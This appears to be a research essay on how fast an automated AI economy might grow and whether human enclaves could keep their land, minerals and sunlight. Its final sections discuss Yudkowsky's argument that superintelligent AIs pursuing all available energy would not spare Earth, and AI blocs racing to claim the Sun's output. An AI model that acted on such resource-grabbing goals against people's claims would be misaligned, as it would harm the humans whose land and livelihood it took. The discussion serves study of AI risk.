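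Solar power also adds some heat, because panels are dark. If a desert reflects 30 per cent of sunlight and the thin film laid over it reflects 10 per cent, the film absorbs an extra 20 per cent. It also delivers 20 per cent of the sunlight as electricity (25 per cent efficiency, less a fifth for losses), so each watt of electricity comes with about a watt of new heat. Panels over forest, which is already dark, would add almost none. Balbi and Lingam give a lower figure of 0.3 watts of heat per watt of electricity, because they assume a perfect panel that turns all the light it absorbs into power. On either estimate, solar power adds much less heat than nuclear power.

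An enclave could keep all the land a treaty promised it and still lose its harvests to heat from factories on the other side of the world. To prevent this, the treaty would have to cap how much non-solar energy the whole outside economy uses, and the enclave would need some way to enforce the cap. Outsiders would have little reason of their own to limit their energy use before the heat ruined crops. Warmer air would make cooling more expensive for them, but liquid-cooled chips can run in weather that kills wheat.

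### Reserves, resources and the elements for solar power

Unlike heat, minerals stay where they are, and an enclave that sits on a deposit can refuse to let anyone mine it. Geologists distinguish resources, which are concentrations of a mineral that might one day be worth extracting, from reserves, the part that miners could now extract at a profit. A higher price or a new process can therefore turn resources into reserves, and exploration adds to both.

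The materials needed for the thin-film solar system, including its cables, converters, iron-air batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, roughly indicate which elements would run short first. The amounts below are in millions of tonnes. Reserves are 2026 figures from the US Geological Survey (USGS), *Mineral commodity summaries 2026*, and the last column is reserves divided by the need per terawatt.

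| Element | For 18 terawatts (today's energy use) | For 100 terawatts | For 1 petawatt | For 6 petawatts (all land) | World reserves | Power the reserves would cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18.3 | at most 0.19 | about 60 terawatts |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | about 70 terawatts |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 74 | 6.0 | about 480 terawatts |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | about 540 terawatts |
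| Copper | 16 | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | about 1.1 petawatts |
| Lead | 1.1 | 6.1 | 61 | 361 | 95 | about 1.6 petawatts |
| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | about 3.2 petawatts |
| Zinc | 0.38 | 2.1 | 21 | 125 | 240 | about 11 petawatts |

Caesium and iodine, which both go into the film's perovskite layers, would run out first, before the system reached 100 terawatts. Both shortages look solvable. Seawater holds far more iodine than the mines do, though extracting it would cost more, and engineers could probably design a perovskite without caesium. Tin and nickel would run short at around half a petawatt. Tin helps carry charge out of the cell. Nickel goes mostly into the batteries, so a different battery would save most of it.

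Copper reserves would run out before solar panels covered most of the world's land. The 980 million tonnes in reserves are enough for 1.1 petawatts of panels, less than a fifth of the 6-petawatt all-land ceiling. USGS puts identified copper that has not yet been mined at 1.5 billion tonnes, enough for 1.7 petawatts, and estimates that another 3.5 billion tonnes remain undiscovered. Together these come to 5 billion tonnes, close to the 5.3 billion needed to reach the ceiling. Copper would therefore last until panels covered most land only if miners found and extracted almost all the copper that geologists think exists, including any under protected land.

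Aluminium could replace much of the copper. It already carries the current in the long-distance line, and USGS lists it as a substitute in electrical equipment. An aluminium wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to match a copper one, but it weighs half as much. Replacing all 884 million tonnes of copper in a one-petawatt system would take roughly 440 million tonnes of aluminium, about six years of present smelter output. Making that aluminium would use some 2 billion tonnes of bauxite, its ore, out of world resources that USGS puts at 55 to 75 billion tonnes.

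The speed of mining may matter more than the size of the stock. Mines produced 23 million tonnes of copper in 2025, so a one-petawatt system would use 38 years of output at that rate. The table covers one set of equipment, but the thin film lasts a year. If recyclers recovered 95 per cent of the copper each year, a one-petawatt system would still lose 44 million tonnes annually, almost twice what mines now produce. The economy would therefore still need ore after it stopped growing.

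An enclave's copper deposit could be valuable to an AI-driven economy. Suppose the enclave's hills hold 5 million tonnes of copper, or 0.5 per cent of world reserves. That would be enough for nearly 6 terawatts of thin-film solar, a third of the energy the world uses today. Copper miners typically process about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal, so extracting the copper would mean digging up and crushing about a billion tonnes of the inhabitants' hills.

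### Metals for chips

Chipmakers use some elements in much smaller quantities. Gallium goes into power electronics and radio chips, and germanium into optical fibre and some transistors. Their supply depends more on who refines them than on who owns the ore. According to USGS, China produced 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium. It put export controls on the metal in August 2023 and banned all gallium exports to the United States in December 2024. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped making primary gallium between 2013 and 2016. Companies have now announced new projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea.

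Germanium occurs in some zinc ores and in lignite, a soft brown coal. USGS gives no reliable figure for world reserves because few countries report how much they have. The agency lists silicon and gallium arsenide as substitutes in some electronic uses.

China's export controls tested how quickly a large economy can replace a dominant supplier. *Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals* (Kumar, 2026) concludes that the United States coped well, turning to Japanese, German and Canadian suppliers for gallium, and to recycling, some domestic production and a wider range of sources for germanium. But *US mineral supply chains remain exposed to China chokehold*, a report on the USGS data, notes that the country still imports all its caesium, gallium, indium and tantalum. By the USGS count, China restricts exports of 14 minerals to the United States.

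If the United States could find other suppliers after losing access to gallium from a country that made almost all the world's supply, an AI economy could do without an enclave that owned one zinc mine. Owning a refinery would give an enclave more leverage, but an AI economy could build a refinery elsewhere more easily than it could replace a river or a mineral deposit.

### Mineral deposits on indigenous land

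Territories that have kept industry out tend to still have their ore in the ground, and indigenous lands are the nearest present-day parallel to enclaves. *Energy transition minerals and their intersection with land-connected peoples* (2022), a study led by the mining scholar John Owen, measured the overlap between mining projects and such lands. It started with a commercial database of 36,395 projects and kept the 5,097 that covered at least one of about thirty minerals for low-carbon energy and had published ore estimates. These minerals included copper, nickel, lithium, aluminium and iron, which data centres, batteries and power lines also need.

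The team drew a circle of 10 kilometres around each project and checked whether it touched indigenous land. No complete map of indigenous land exists, so the team started from an existing global dataset and added places with an arid, polar or tropical rainforest climate and fewer than 100 people per square kilometre within 100 kilometres. To find peasant land, the team looked for sparsely populated farmland outside the rich countries.

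By this method, 54 per cent of the projects were on or near indigenous land, and 69 per cent were on or near indigenous or peasant land. By quantity, 85 per cent of lithium reserves and resources and 75 per cent of manganese reserves and resources were on or near indigenous land.

These shares are upper estimates of what an indigenous community could withhold. A mine 9 kilometres outside a boundary counts as "near" it, and a remote desert can meet the conditions on climate and population even if no community there has a recognised claim. Only 29 per cent of the projects on or near indigenous land touched areas where indigenous peoples are recognised as managing or influencing the land for conservation. More than two thirds of the 5,097 projects were at an early stage, and many early projects never become mines. However, the database leaves out most deposits that no company has explored or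 disclosed. Remote regions probably hold more than their share of those, which would bias the estimates downward.

Despite these limits, the pattern matters for human enclaves. Miners work accessible deposits first, so a growing share of what remains lies under land where people have resisted mining or industry never arrived. A world that confined industry to 1 per cent of its surface, as in *AI 2040: Plan A*, would leave most of its ore under the preserves unless planners drew the industrial zones around the deposits.

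### Which resources outsiders could most easily do without

How hard it would be for outsiders to replace an enclave's share of a resource depends on the size of the AI economy. The ranking below is a judgement based on the costs worked out so far. It runs from 1, for the resource outsiders could most easily do without, to 5, for the one they would find hardest to do without.

| What the enclave holds | What outsiders could use instead | Rank at today's demand | Rank at 1 petawatt |
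|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny land | Other sunny land | 1 | 5 |
| Cooling water | Dry cooling or seawater | 2 | 3 |
| Gallium, germanium, caesium or iodine | Other refiners, seawater or a new design | 3 | 2 |
| Copper, nickel or tin | Other deposits, aluminium or recycling | 4 | 4 |
| A dam site or grid connection | Gas plants, or solar farms with batteries | 5 | 1 |

Sunny land rises from 1 to 5 because data centres need little of it today, but at a petawatt no other material or method on Earth's surface would replace it. A dam site or grid connection falls from 5 to 1 because it saves a developer years of waiting now but would provide a negligible share of a petawatt.

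Water is slightly harder to replace at large scale than the minor elements, though the two are close enough that a reasonable person could swap their ranks. Designing a cell without caesium is a one-time expense, whereas a data centre cooled without water uses extra electricity every year. Copper, nickel and tin are hard to replace throughout, because new mines are slow to open and substitutes such as aluminium wire or a different battery also need ore.

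An enclave's place in this order could depend on exactly what it holds. Most copper deposits contain a small share of the world's copper, but known caesium is concentrated in a few places, and an enclave that owned one of them could matter a great deal until engineers found a way to do without the element. A single valley of 500 square kilometres would be negligible even to an economy using a petawatt of power, and outsiders would notice the loss of land only if many enclaves withheld theirs at once.

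## How soon demand would reach protected land

Of the resources enclaves would hold, sunny land is the one outsiders can most easily do without today, but it would be the hardest to do without in an economy that uses a petawatt. How soon outsiders would want an enclave's land depends on how quickly the AI economy grows to that size. On the slowest estimate below, demand would use up the world's land in about 80 years. On the fastest, that would take a few months once machines could do all the work.

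### From a doubling time to a date

If a quantity doubles at a steady pace, the time it takes to reach a limit is

time to limit = doubling time × log₂(limit ÷ present use)

The base-2 logarithm (log₂) of the limit divided by the current quantity is the number of doublings needed to reach the limit. A quantity at one eighth of its limit is three doublings away, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If it doubles every two years, it reaches the limit in six years.

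The limit here is the 6 petawatts that thin-film panels would supply if they covered all land. Data centres drew 55 gigawatts in 2025, so their demand would have to grow about 109,000-fold, or 16.7 doublings, to reach it. If machines automate the whole economy, all energy use grows, and reaching the limit from today's 18 terawatts would take a 333-fold increase, or 8.4 doublings.

The table applies the formula to five growth rates. The two for data centres are the growth that the International Energy Agency projects to 2030 and the growth in AI chip capacity that Epoch AI measures. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, calculated the two for the automated economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts. The last is a physical limit on how fast the thin-film solar system could copy itself.

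| What grows, and how fast | Doubling time | Doublings to 6 petawatts | Time to 6 petawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre power, at the IEA's pace | 4.8 years | 16.7 | about 80 years |
| Data centre power, at the pace of chip capacity | 9 months | 16.7 | about 12 and a half years |
| All energy use, with factories running their present hours | 1.1 years | 8.4 | about 9 years |
| All energy use, with factories running every hour of the week | 6 months | 8.4 | about 4 years |
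| All energy use, at the physical limit for thin-film solar | 10 days to a month | 8.4 | 12 weeks to 8 months |

For comparison, world electricity demand is growing by 3.6 per cent in 2026, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. If all energy use grew that fast, it would double about every 20 years and take more than 160 years to reach the limit.

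The wait depends much less on the exact limit than on the doubling time. Present-day solar farms covering all land would supply only 0.75 to 1.5 petawatts, but demand would reach that lower limit just two or three doublings sooner. Halving the doubling time would halve the whole wait.

### Whether data centre power can keep pace with chips

The 80-year figure extrapolates far beyond the IEA's projection, which ends in 2035. The agency also expects growth to slow from its present rate. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50 per cent in 2025. At that rate it would grow more than sevenfold in five years, but the agency expects it only to triple by 2030. Total demand is growing more slowly than AI demand because it includes ordinary data centres.

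The estimate based on chips errs in the other direction. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so power use grows more slowly than capacity. OpenAI's data centre power tripled in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing capacity grew about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If the whole industry became more efficient at the same rate, its power use would double about every 13 months and reach 6 petawatts in about 18 years.

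Other measures give similar results. According to Epoch AI, the power of the largest single AI site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and its computing capacity every seven. Ostrovsky (2026) estimated in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that data centre power roughly doubles each year, because AI companies have enlarged their models faster than engineers have improved efficiency. At these rates, data centres would reach the limit in 14 to 17 years.

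None of these trends could continue that long by itself. After 8.4 doublings, data centres would draw 18 terawatts, as much as the whole world uses now. Long before that, they would need more steel, copper, panels and construction crews than today's industry can supply. Data centres could keep doubling beyond that point only if mines and factories grew at a similar pace, so the date when demand would reach protected land depends mainly on how fast industry can reproduce itself.

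### Robots that build more robots

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note, Davidson and Hadshar estimated how fast industry could grow by asking how long a stock of robots and factories would take to double. They assumed present-day physical technology and cheap, plentiful AI to control it, and described the note as rough.

Davidson and Hadshar's preferred method compares what factories produce with what they cost. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 of value in 2022 for every $5.4 of physical capital. If all that output were new factories and machines, the stock of capital would double in about two years. The calculation leaves out wages and the time it takes to build a complex plant, both of which would slow growth. It also leaves out night shifts, which robots could work, and better management by AI, which they thought might shorten the doubling time by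 a factor of two to four. They settled on a doubling time of about a year or less.

Davidson and Hadshar gave less weight to their other method, which estimates how quickly a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock and is twice as productive per hour would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price is based on existing factories, whose cost their owners spread over perhaps ten years. Doubling the number of robots every year would require new factories at once, and building those quickly costs more. These corrections lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. Removing the salaries of engineers and managers from the cost of a robot brings it back to about a year.

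Even before robots replace them, human workers directed by AI might raise physical output about tenfold. That estimate comes from multiplying three rough gains: twofold from more productive workers, threefold from better-run firms and twofold from office workers moving into manual jobs. If energy use rose in proportion, the increase would account for 3.3 of the 8.4 doublings. Energy use might rise less, since better-run factories waste less energy.

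Growth would also speed up as manufacturers learned to make robots more cheaply. Judging by other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every third doubling. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the remaining 2.4 take about seven months. The AI economy would then reach the land limit in about five years, compared with more than eight if every doubling took a year.

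### How input-output tables give a growth rate

Binder replaced these averages with a detailed account of what each industry needs. Every few years the US government publishes input-output tables, which record purchases among about 400 industries. An aluminium smelter, for example, buys ore, electricity and machine repairs. Other tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry holds and how fast they wear out.

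An economy grows fastest when it puts all its output back into production. Some of the output replaces materials that producers use up, some replaces worn-out equipment, and the rest becomes new capacity. In symbols, x = Ax + Dx + gBx, where x lists each industry's output, the tables A, D and B give the materials, replacements and capital needed per dollar of output, and g is the unknown growth rate.

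In a one-industry example with invented numbers, each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials, wears out 5 cents of equipment, and requires 75 cents of buildings and machines. The remaining 45 cents can expand that capital by 60 per cent a year. With continuous growth, the doubling time is 0.69 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.2 years. With hundreds of industries, the calculation also gives the mix of industries that grows fastest, which has far more machinery, metals and construction than today's economy and far fewer consumer goods.

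In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder assumed that machines do all the work and that technology otherwise stays the same. With free labour, he found a doubling time of 1.1 years if factories run as they do now and six months if they never stop. He then added costs one at a time.

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time, running day and night with normal stoppages | Doubling time, never stopping |
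|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months | 6 months |
| Plus the cost of robots and computers | 11 months | 7 months |
| Plus mines and oil wells that need twice the equipment | 12 months | 7 months |
| Plus delays in building and delivery | 14 months | 9 months |
| Plus consumption of part of the output | 26 months | 15 months |

Robots and computers add little because they would quickly pay for themselves. Binder priced a robot at $30,000 and its work at $30 an hour, so a robot working almost constantly would repay its cost in about six weeks. Consumption matters far more. In the last row, the automated economy would take 10 to 18 years to reach the land limit.

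Most of the rates in the table assume that energy comes mainly from fossil fuels, which could not power such an economy for long. Binder calculated that with solar panels and four-hour batteries at the prices expected in 2030, the economy would double about every 18 months, even if people consumed nothing. At that rate, it would reach the limit in about 13 years.

The economy would also need time to change over, because it would start with few robots and too few machine tools. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double after full automation and two more to double again. If each later doubling took 1.1 years, energy use would reach the limit about 13 years after full automation, instead of nine.

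Better production methods would shorten these times. In a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder let producers change their methods once machine labour became cheap. They would stop building offices and canteens, build equipment that wears out sooner, and return to some older techniques that used more labour and less machinery. If labour were free, American production methods from 1947 would support more than twice the growth rate that today's methods would. With these changes, Binder's central estimate of the doubling time fell to four to eight months, and growth would reach the limit in about three to six years. He was confident that a factory without people needs no offices, but less sure how cheaply engineers could build short-lived machines.

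### Energy payback sets the fastest possible pace

A power source must run for its energy payback time before it has generated enough energy to build a copy of itself. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 a day has a payback time of ten days. If all the output goes into making more panels, the stock grows by a tenth each day and doubles in about seven days, or 0.69 times the payback time.

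Large solar farms with today's silicon panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them. Much of the panels' material serves to make them last for decades. That durability would matter little in an economy that doubled every few months, because panels that wore out after a year would by then be a small part of the total.

Building the thin-film system, with batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, would take about 0.9 megajoules for each watt it delivers. One watt supplies 0.9 megajoules in 900,000 seconds, so the system would take a little over ten days to supply the energy used to build it. The doubling time would be about a week if factories and delivery took no energy or time.

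Factories take energy and time to build. An aluminium smelter's pot, for instance, must run for about 16 days before it has used as much energy making aluminium as it took to build. Today's smelters spread that energy over many years of production, but in an economy that doubles every few weeks, most factories are new and have made little. Including the factories and the time needed to build them raises the estimated doubling time to about 16 days. The estimate ranges from about ten days to a month across different designs, with delays of up to 12 days at each step in the supply chain.

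This range covers only the energy system, and the economy as a whole would take at least this long to double. Chips, vehicles and robots have longer supply chains, which might not be able to double in weeks. The design also relies on a battery catalyst that would need to last a year, but researchers have run it for only hundreds of hours.

Some living things reproduce on a similar timescale. Forethought notes that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. If energy use doubled every six weeks, it would reach the limit in just under a year. These animals show that complex things can multiply quickly, though a rat's body is much easier to supply than a chip factory.

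### What an enclave's size changes

Protecting land lowers the limit on how far the AI economy can grow, so the economy reaches that limit sooner. If the economy cannot use a share s of the land, it loses log₂(1 ÷ (1 − s)) doublings. Protecting 10 per cent of the land removes 0.15 of a doubling, so an economy that doubles every 1.1 years would run out of land two months earlier. The table assumes that the protected land is of average quality.

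| Land closed to the AI economy | Doublings lost | How much sooner the limit arrives, at 1.1 years per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 square kilometres | 0.0001 | about 1 hour |
| 10 per cent of all land | 0.15 | 2 months |
| Half of all land | 1 | 13 months |
| 90 per cent of all land | 3.3 | 3.7 years |
| 99 per cent of all land | 6.6 | 7.3 years |

The same numbers measure what outsiders would gain by breaking their promise. Seizing an enclave the size of Lebanon would let the AI economy grow for about one more hour, and seizing a tenth of the world's land would give it two more months. If the economy doubled every 4.8 years, the IEA's pace for data centres, seizing that tenth would give it about nine more months. Even a slight risk of war, sabotage or frightened investors could outweigh that gain.

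This argument is strongest while the economy is growing. Once growth stopped, a tenth of the land would keep supplying a tenth of the power, or 600 terawatts, which is more than 30 times what the world uses now. An AI economy that expected to last for centuries would weigh the drawbacks of seizing the land against that permanent gain. A bloc might also seize the land for fear that a rival would take it first.

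The argument also reverses for very large preserves. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, machines get 1 per cent of the world's land. Covering all of that with thin-film solar panels would supply 60 terawatts, only 1.7 doublings above present energy use. If energy use doubled every 1.1 years, the industrial zones would run out of room in under two years, while the preserves would have room for seven more years of growth. The scenario limits this pressure by capping growth in robot and computing production, but the cap of fourfold a year would still allow a doubling every six months.

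### Reasons to expect slower growth

Some obstacles delay the start of rapid growth, and each postpones the date when demand reaches protected land by the length of its delay. Others slow every doubling, so their effect grows with the number of doublings.

Queues for grid connections mostly delay demand. The IEA finds that shortages of connections, turbines and memory chips have made the fastest near-term scenarios less likely, and the memory shortage should last until at least the end of 2027. But the agency thinks investment to relieve these shortages could push demand above its central projection after 2030. Ostrovsky points out that energy costs little compared with chips, so AI companies can pay for quick alternatives to waiting for a connection. Elon Musk's AI company opened a 140-megawatt data centre in 122 days by installing gas turbines, which polluted the air in nearby Memphis neighbourhoods.

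Binder's calculation includes construction delays, which slow every doubling. If new buildings took two years on average to become useful instead of six months, the doubling time would rise from just over a year to about 1.4 years, and growth would reach the limit about three years later.

Demand might also stop growing before it reached protected land. The IEA estimates that faster economic growth from AI would raise world energy demand by only 1 to 4 per cent by 2035, because the growth would be mostly in office work and in rich countries. This estimate assumes that AI helps with some tasks in an economy like today's, so it is a poor guide to an economy in which robots do all the work.

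Demand from human wants would probably fall far short of the land limit. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If energy use also rose tenfold, it would reach 180 terawatts, or 3 per cent of the limit. Mansions and new services could raise that, but most of the remaining growth would have to serve something other than ordinary consumption, such as computing, weapons or the growth of the machine economy itself. Binder expects competition to drive this growth. If two countries started out equal and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the industry after two years. This is a good reason to expect rivals to build quickly, though a weaker one if they can agree on limits and check each other's factories.

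Some tasks might be hard to automate, but Binder argues that people freed from all other work could do them. If machines could do 19 tasks in 20, production could grow about 20-fold before it ran short of workers. That is 4.3 doublings, about half the way to the land limit. Binder expects that machines could do the remaining tasks by then.

Governments could restrict growth by law. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) weighed nine counterarguments to explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation, and concluded that none decisively ruled it out. Binder argues that builders would move to whichever country allowed them, and that countries that refused would fall behind. If he is right, states that could not stop factories from spreading might also be unable to keep them out of an enclave. If states could enforce a cap on growth, they might use the same inspectors to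 protect the enclave.

There is also little sign yet that AI is speeding up its own development. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. However, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains in an interview published on 29 November. Binder's growth rates don't require AI to speed up research, but they do require machines that can do all the work. DeepMind, whose programmers still supervise most code changes, does not yet have such machines. Its report is therefore evidence of a later start, but provides little evidence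 about the doubling time afterwards.

The start date is the least certain part of the calculation. Binder writes that nobody knows whether AI able to do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. According to a note introducing a repost of Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. The objection is fair, because an input-output table measures what factories could do if their owners reinvested everything, but it cannot predict whether owners, voters and governments would let that happen.

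### The best sites fill first

Demand would reach an enclave on good land well before panels covered the Earth, because builders start with the sunniest, flattest and best-connected sites and move to worse ones as those fill. Thin film on the best tenth of the world's land would supply about 600 terawatts. If energy use doubled every 1.1 years, it would reach that level in about five and a half years, more than three and a half years before the overall limit. The best hundredth would be full in under two years.

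Good sites would also rise in price before they were all in use. Once desert beside a factory became scarce, a developer would pay extra to lease it instead of desert 3,000 kilometres away, up to the cost of the longer power line. In the thin-film system, replacing a 100-kilometre line with a 3,000-kilometre one would add more than three weeks to the energy payback time. The faster the economy grew, the more this delay would matter, and the more builders would want land close to existing industry.

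Today's campuses show how quickly solar farms could fill the land around one site. The area within 100 kilometres of Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, is about 31,000 square kilometres. If present-day solar farms covered all of it, including the part that is Lake Michigan, they would supply roughly 160 to 310 gigawatts. The campus needs about 1.2 gigawatts at its peak. If its demand doubled every ten months, as the record for the largest site has, and solar power met all of it, the farms would fill the circle in six or seven years. At the same pace, solar farms for the world's data centres would take about 14 years to fill all land, even with thin-film panels. Amazon would probably build elsewhere or use gas or nuclear power long before the circle was full, but by then an enclave 50 kilometres away would have had many offers for its fields.

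A mineral deposit could attract buyers sooner than land would, since known caesium reserves would run out once energy use reached about 60 terawatts, less than two doublings above today's level.

People in a remote enclave might see little sign of danger until late. If thin-film solar panels supplied all the world's energy today, they would cover 0.3 per cent of the land. After five doublings, or five and a half years at the pace of one every 1.1 years, they would still cover less than 10 per cent. They would cover the rest in less than four more years. An enclave that waited for panels to appear on its horizon before strengthening its guarantee might have only one or two doublings left to do it.

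## Whether industry in space would relieve the pressure on Earth

On the faster estimates, solar panels would run out of land within a few years of full automation. But almost all of the Sun's light misses the Earth, and some people expect the AI economy to move into space to collect it and leave the planet alone. They assume that space holds far more energy and matter than Earth, that machines work well there, and that an economy with that much room will not take what people hold.

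Far more solar energy is available in space than on Earth. The Sun gives off about 380 trillion terawatts, of which the Earth intercepts about 173,000. Thin-film solar panels covering all the Earth's land would deliver 6,000. Space has less of an advantage in matter. Most of the solar system's mass outside the Sun is gas in the giant planets, and Earth alone has about half the mass of the four rocky planets. The asteroids, which would be the easiest to mine, together have about 1/2,500 of the Earth's mass, though that is still more than two billion billion tonnes.

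Machines are better suited to space than people are. Moravec called the sunlit vacuum benign for mechanics, electronics and optics but lethal for organic life. Solar panels in some orbits are always in sunlight, so they need few batteries. However, radiation damages chips, which are hard to repair in space.

The argument is weakest at its last step, which assumes that industry would leave Earth once it could operate in space. A company that opens a second mine does not usually close the first, and an AI economy could use both Earth and the asteroids, so industry would need some other reason to leave.

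### A push off the planet

Moravec expected companies to move into space because of the high taxes he envisioned on large or dangerous plants, and because competition for Earth's customers would force them to carry out huge research projects. They could do that research cheaply in space, where they could build large structures, compute on a vast scale and isolate dangerous organisms. A company would send a small "seed" colony to an asteroid or minor moon, where it would use local material and sunlight to grow to almost any size. The finished colony might exchange only information with its parent company, sending product designs and receiving news of the market. He thought voters might put Earth's moon off limits, especially to companies that would change how it looks.

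The tax would have to apply almost everywhere. A company that could move to one of the poorer, low-tax countries in Moravec's forecast would have less reason to move to an asteroid. An enclave could not levy the tax itself, since the plants that threatened it would be outside its borders.

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, limits on land and growth serve the same purpose as Moravec's taxes, since industry has only 1 per cent of the land. In the epilogue, everyone gets a ticket, which they can sell, to a share of the resources of space. The average share is about a ten-billionth of all that civilisation could ever reach. A ten-billionth of the Sun's output alone would be 38 petawatts, six times what thin-film solar cells covering all the Earth's land could deliver. Such abundance would make it easy to be generous, but a ticket, like a dividend, would last only while others honoured it.

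### Seventy-seven dollars

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, disputed the premise that an economy with room elsewhere would leave Earth alone. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he responded to effective accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. He imagined AIs building a Dyson shell, a swarm of solar collectors dense enough to capture nearly all the Sun's light. The shell would still give off infrared heat, but crops cannot grow on infrared, so the AIs would have to leave a gap in the shell to keep Earth alive.

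If AI-driven economies surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would reduce the energy they collect by a fraction (R ÷ 2d)², where R is the Earth's radius, 6,370 kilometres, and d is its distance from the Sun, 150 million kilometres. That is about 4.5 parts in ten billion. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, is $77. Such a small loss would not by itself be a reason to leave the gap, just as Arnault does not send a stranger $77 merely because he would hardly miss it.

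Yudkowsky also argued that people could not count on buying the sunlight. Those who think the weak can always trade with the strong usually rely on the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia makes hot dogs and buns in fewer hours than Sylvania does. Each country wants 30 of each, which takes Freedonia 26 hours and Sylvania 50 if each works on its own. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 hot dogs, it needs only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

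Both countries gain, but the example assumes that Sylvania continues to exist. The law compares ways of using two workforces, but it does not show that a workforce produces more than others could with the same land and food. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but many no longer earned enough to cover the cost of their hay. Likewise, people's work would have to earn more from the sunlight used to grow their food than machines could earn by using it for solar power.

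The argument also assumes that at least some AIs would want all the light. Yudkowsky reasoned that companies profit most from AIs that pursue hard problems tenaciously, and would replace an AI that was content with a single solar panel in the woods. Some people already state this ambition. In an application to the US Federal Communications Commission, quoted in an FCC (2026) notice, the rocket company SpaceX described its planned satellites as a step towards a "Kardashev II-level civilization". The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by their energy use, and a type II civilisation harnesses the full power of its star.

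### Why the AIs might spare a small share anyway

Yudkowsky deliberately leaves open whether the AIs would care about people. If they did, he wrote, people would not need a large solar system, because eight billion human bodies use 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. Growing their food takes at least a hundred times more power, but his point still holds.

Several commenters on Yudkowsky's essay thought that a slight concern might be enough. One cited the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who has argued that superintelligences might care a little about what happens to people, and added that the researcher Carl Shulman broadly agrees. Another commenter estimated that Arnault has given away about $100 million, which is more than a million times the $77. The essay's defenders answered that he gives to causes he chooses, such as the rebuilding of Notre-Dame,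 and not to any particular stranger.

But humanity would not be a stranger to AIs it had built. One commenter compared humanity to the founder of a tiny business that earned $77 a year. Arnault takes over the business and builds it into a huge company, and the founder asks to keep the $77 a year as a pension. Many people who would refuse a stranger who asked for $77 would grant the founder's request, although nobody knows whether an AI's motives would resemble theirs.

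The size of space matters because an AI economy with more resources would give up a smaller share of them by leaving land to humans. An economy confined to Earth would sacrifice a lot to do this, whereas one that had the Sun's whole output would need only a slight preference for it. An enclave of 10,000 square kilometres receives about 2 terawatts of sunlight on average, or five parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. AIs that devoted a trillionth of the Sun's output to people could light nearly two hundred such enclaves, but not the whole Earth.

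AIs that cared about people might still not protect their territory. Commenters pointed out that AIs could preserve human minds as software, using far fewer resources than preserving a planet would take, or might value some distorted version of human life. People who wanted to stay on their land would need AIs that cared about that wish in particular.

Law or reputation might secure people's share even if AIs felt no affection for them. A commenter suggested that AIs would spare people in order to look trustworthy to other AIs, including any they had yet to meet. Moravec had expected something similar among machines in space, which would be immortal and have enormous memories, so cheating would ruin their chances of joint ventures. This gives AIs a reason to keep promises to one another, but they might not think promises to people matter. It also requires several AIs of comparable strength,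 since a single dominant AI would not need the trust of others.

Yudkowsky's figure has a separate weakness, and correcting it makes the outlook worse for people. It measures the Earth's value as a share of a finished economy, but all the early growth starts on Earth and speeds up whatever follows. If the economy doubled every 1.1 years, sparing a tenth of the land could set a bloc back by two months. Suppose two equal blocs raced to claim the Sun's light and only one of them spared that land. It would stay about a tenth smaller than its rival and might end up with 47 per cent of the light instead of 50. That loss is tens of millions of times larger than the share in Yudkowsky's sum. If both blocs spared the land, neither would fall behind, and the only loss would be a two-month delay. An agreement between rivals could therefore protect an enclave at a smaller loss than restraint by one of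 them.

### Orbital data centres in 2026

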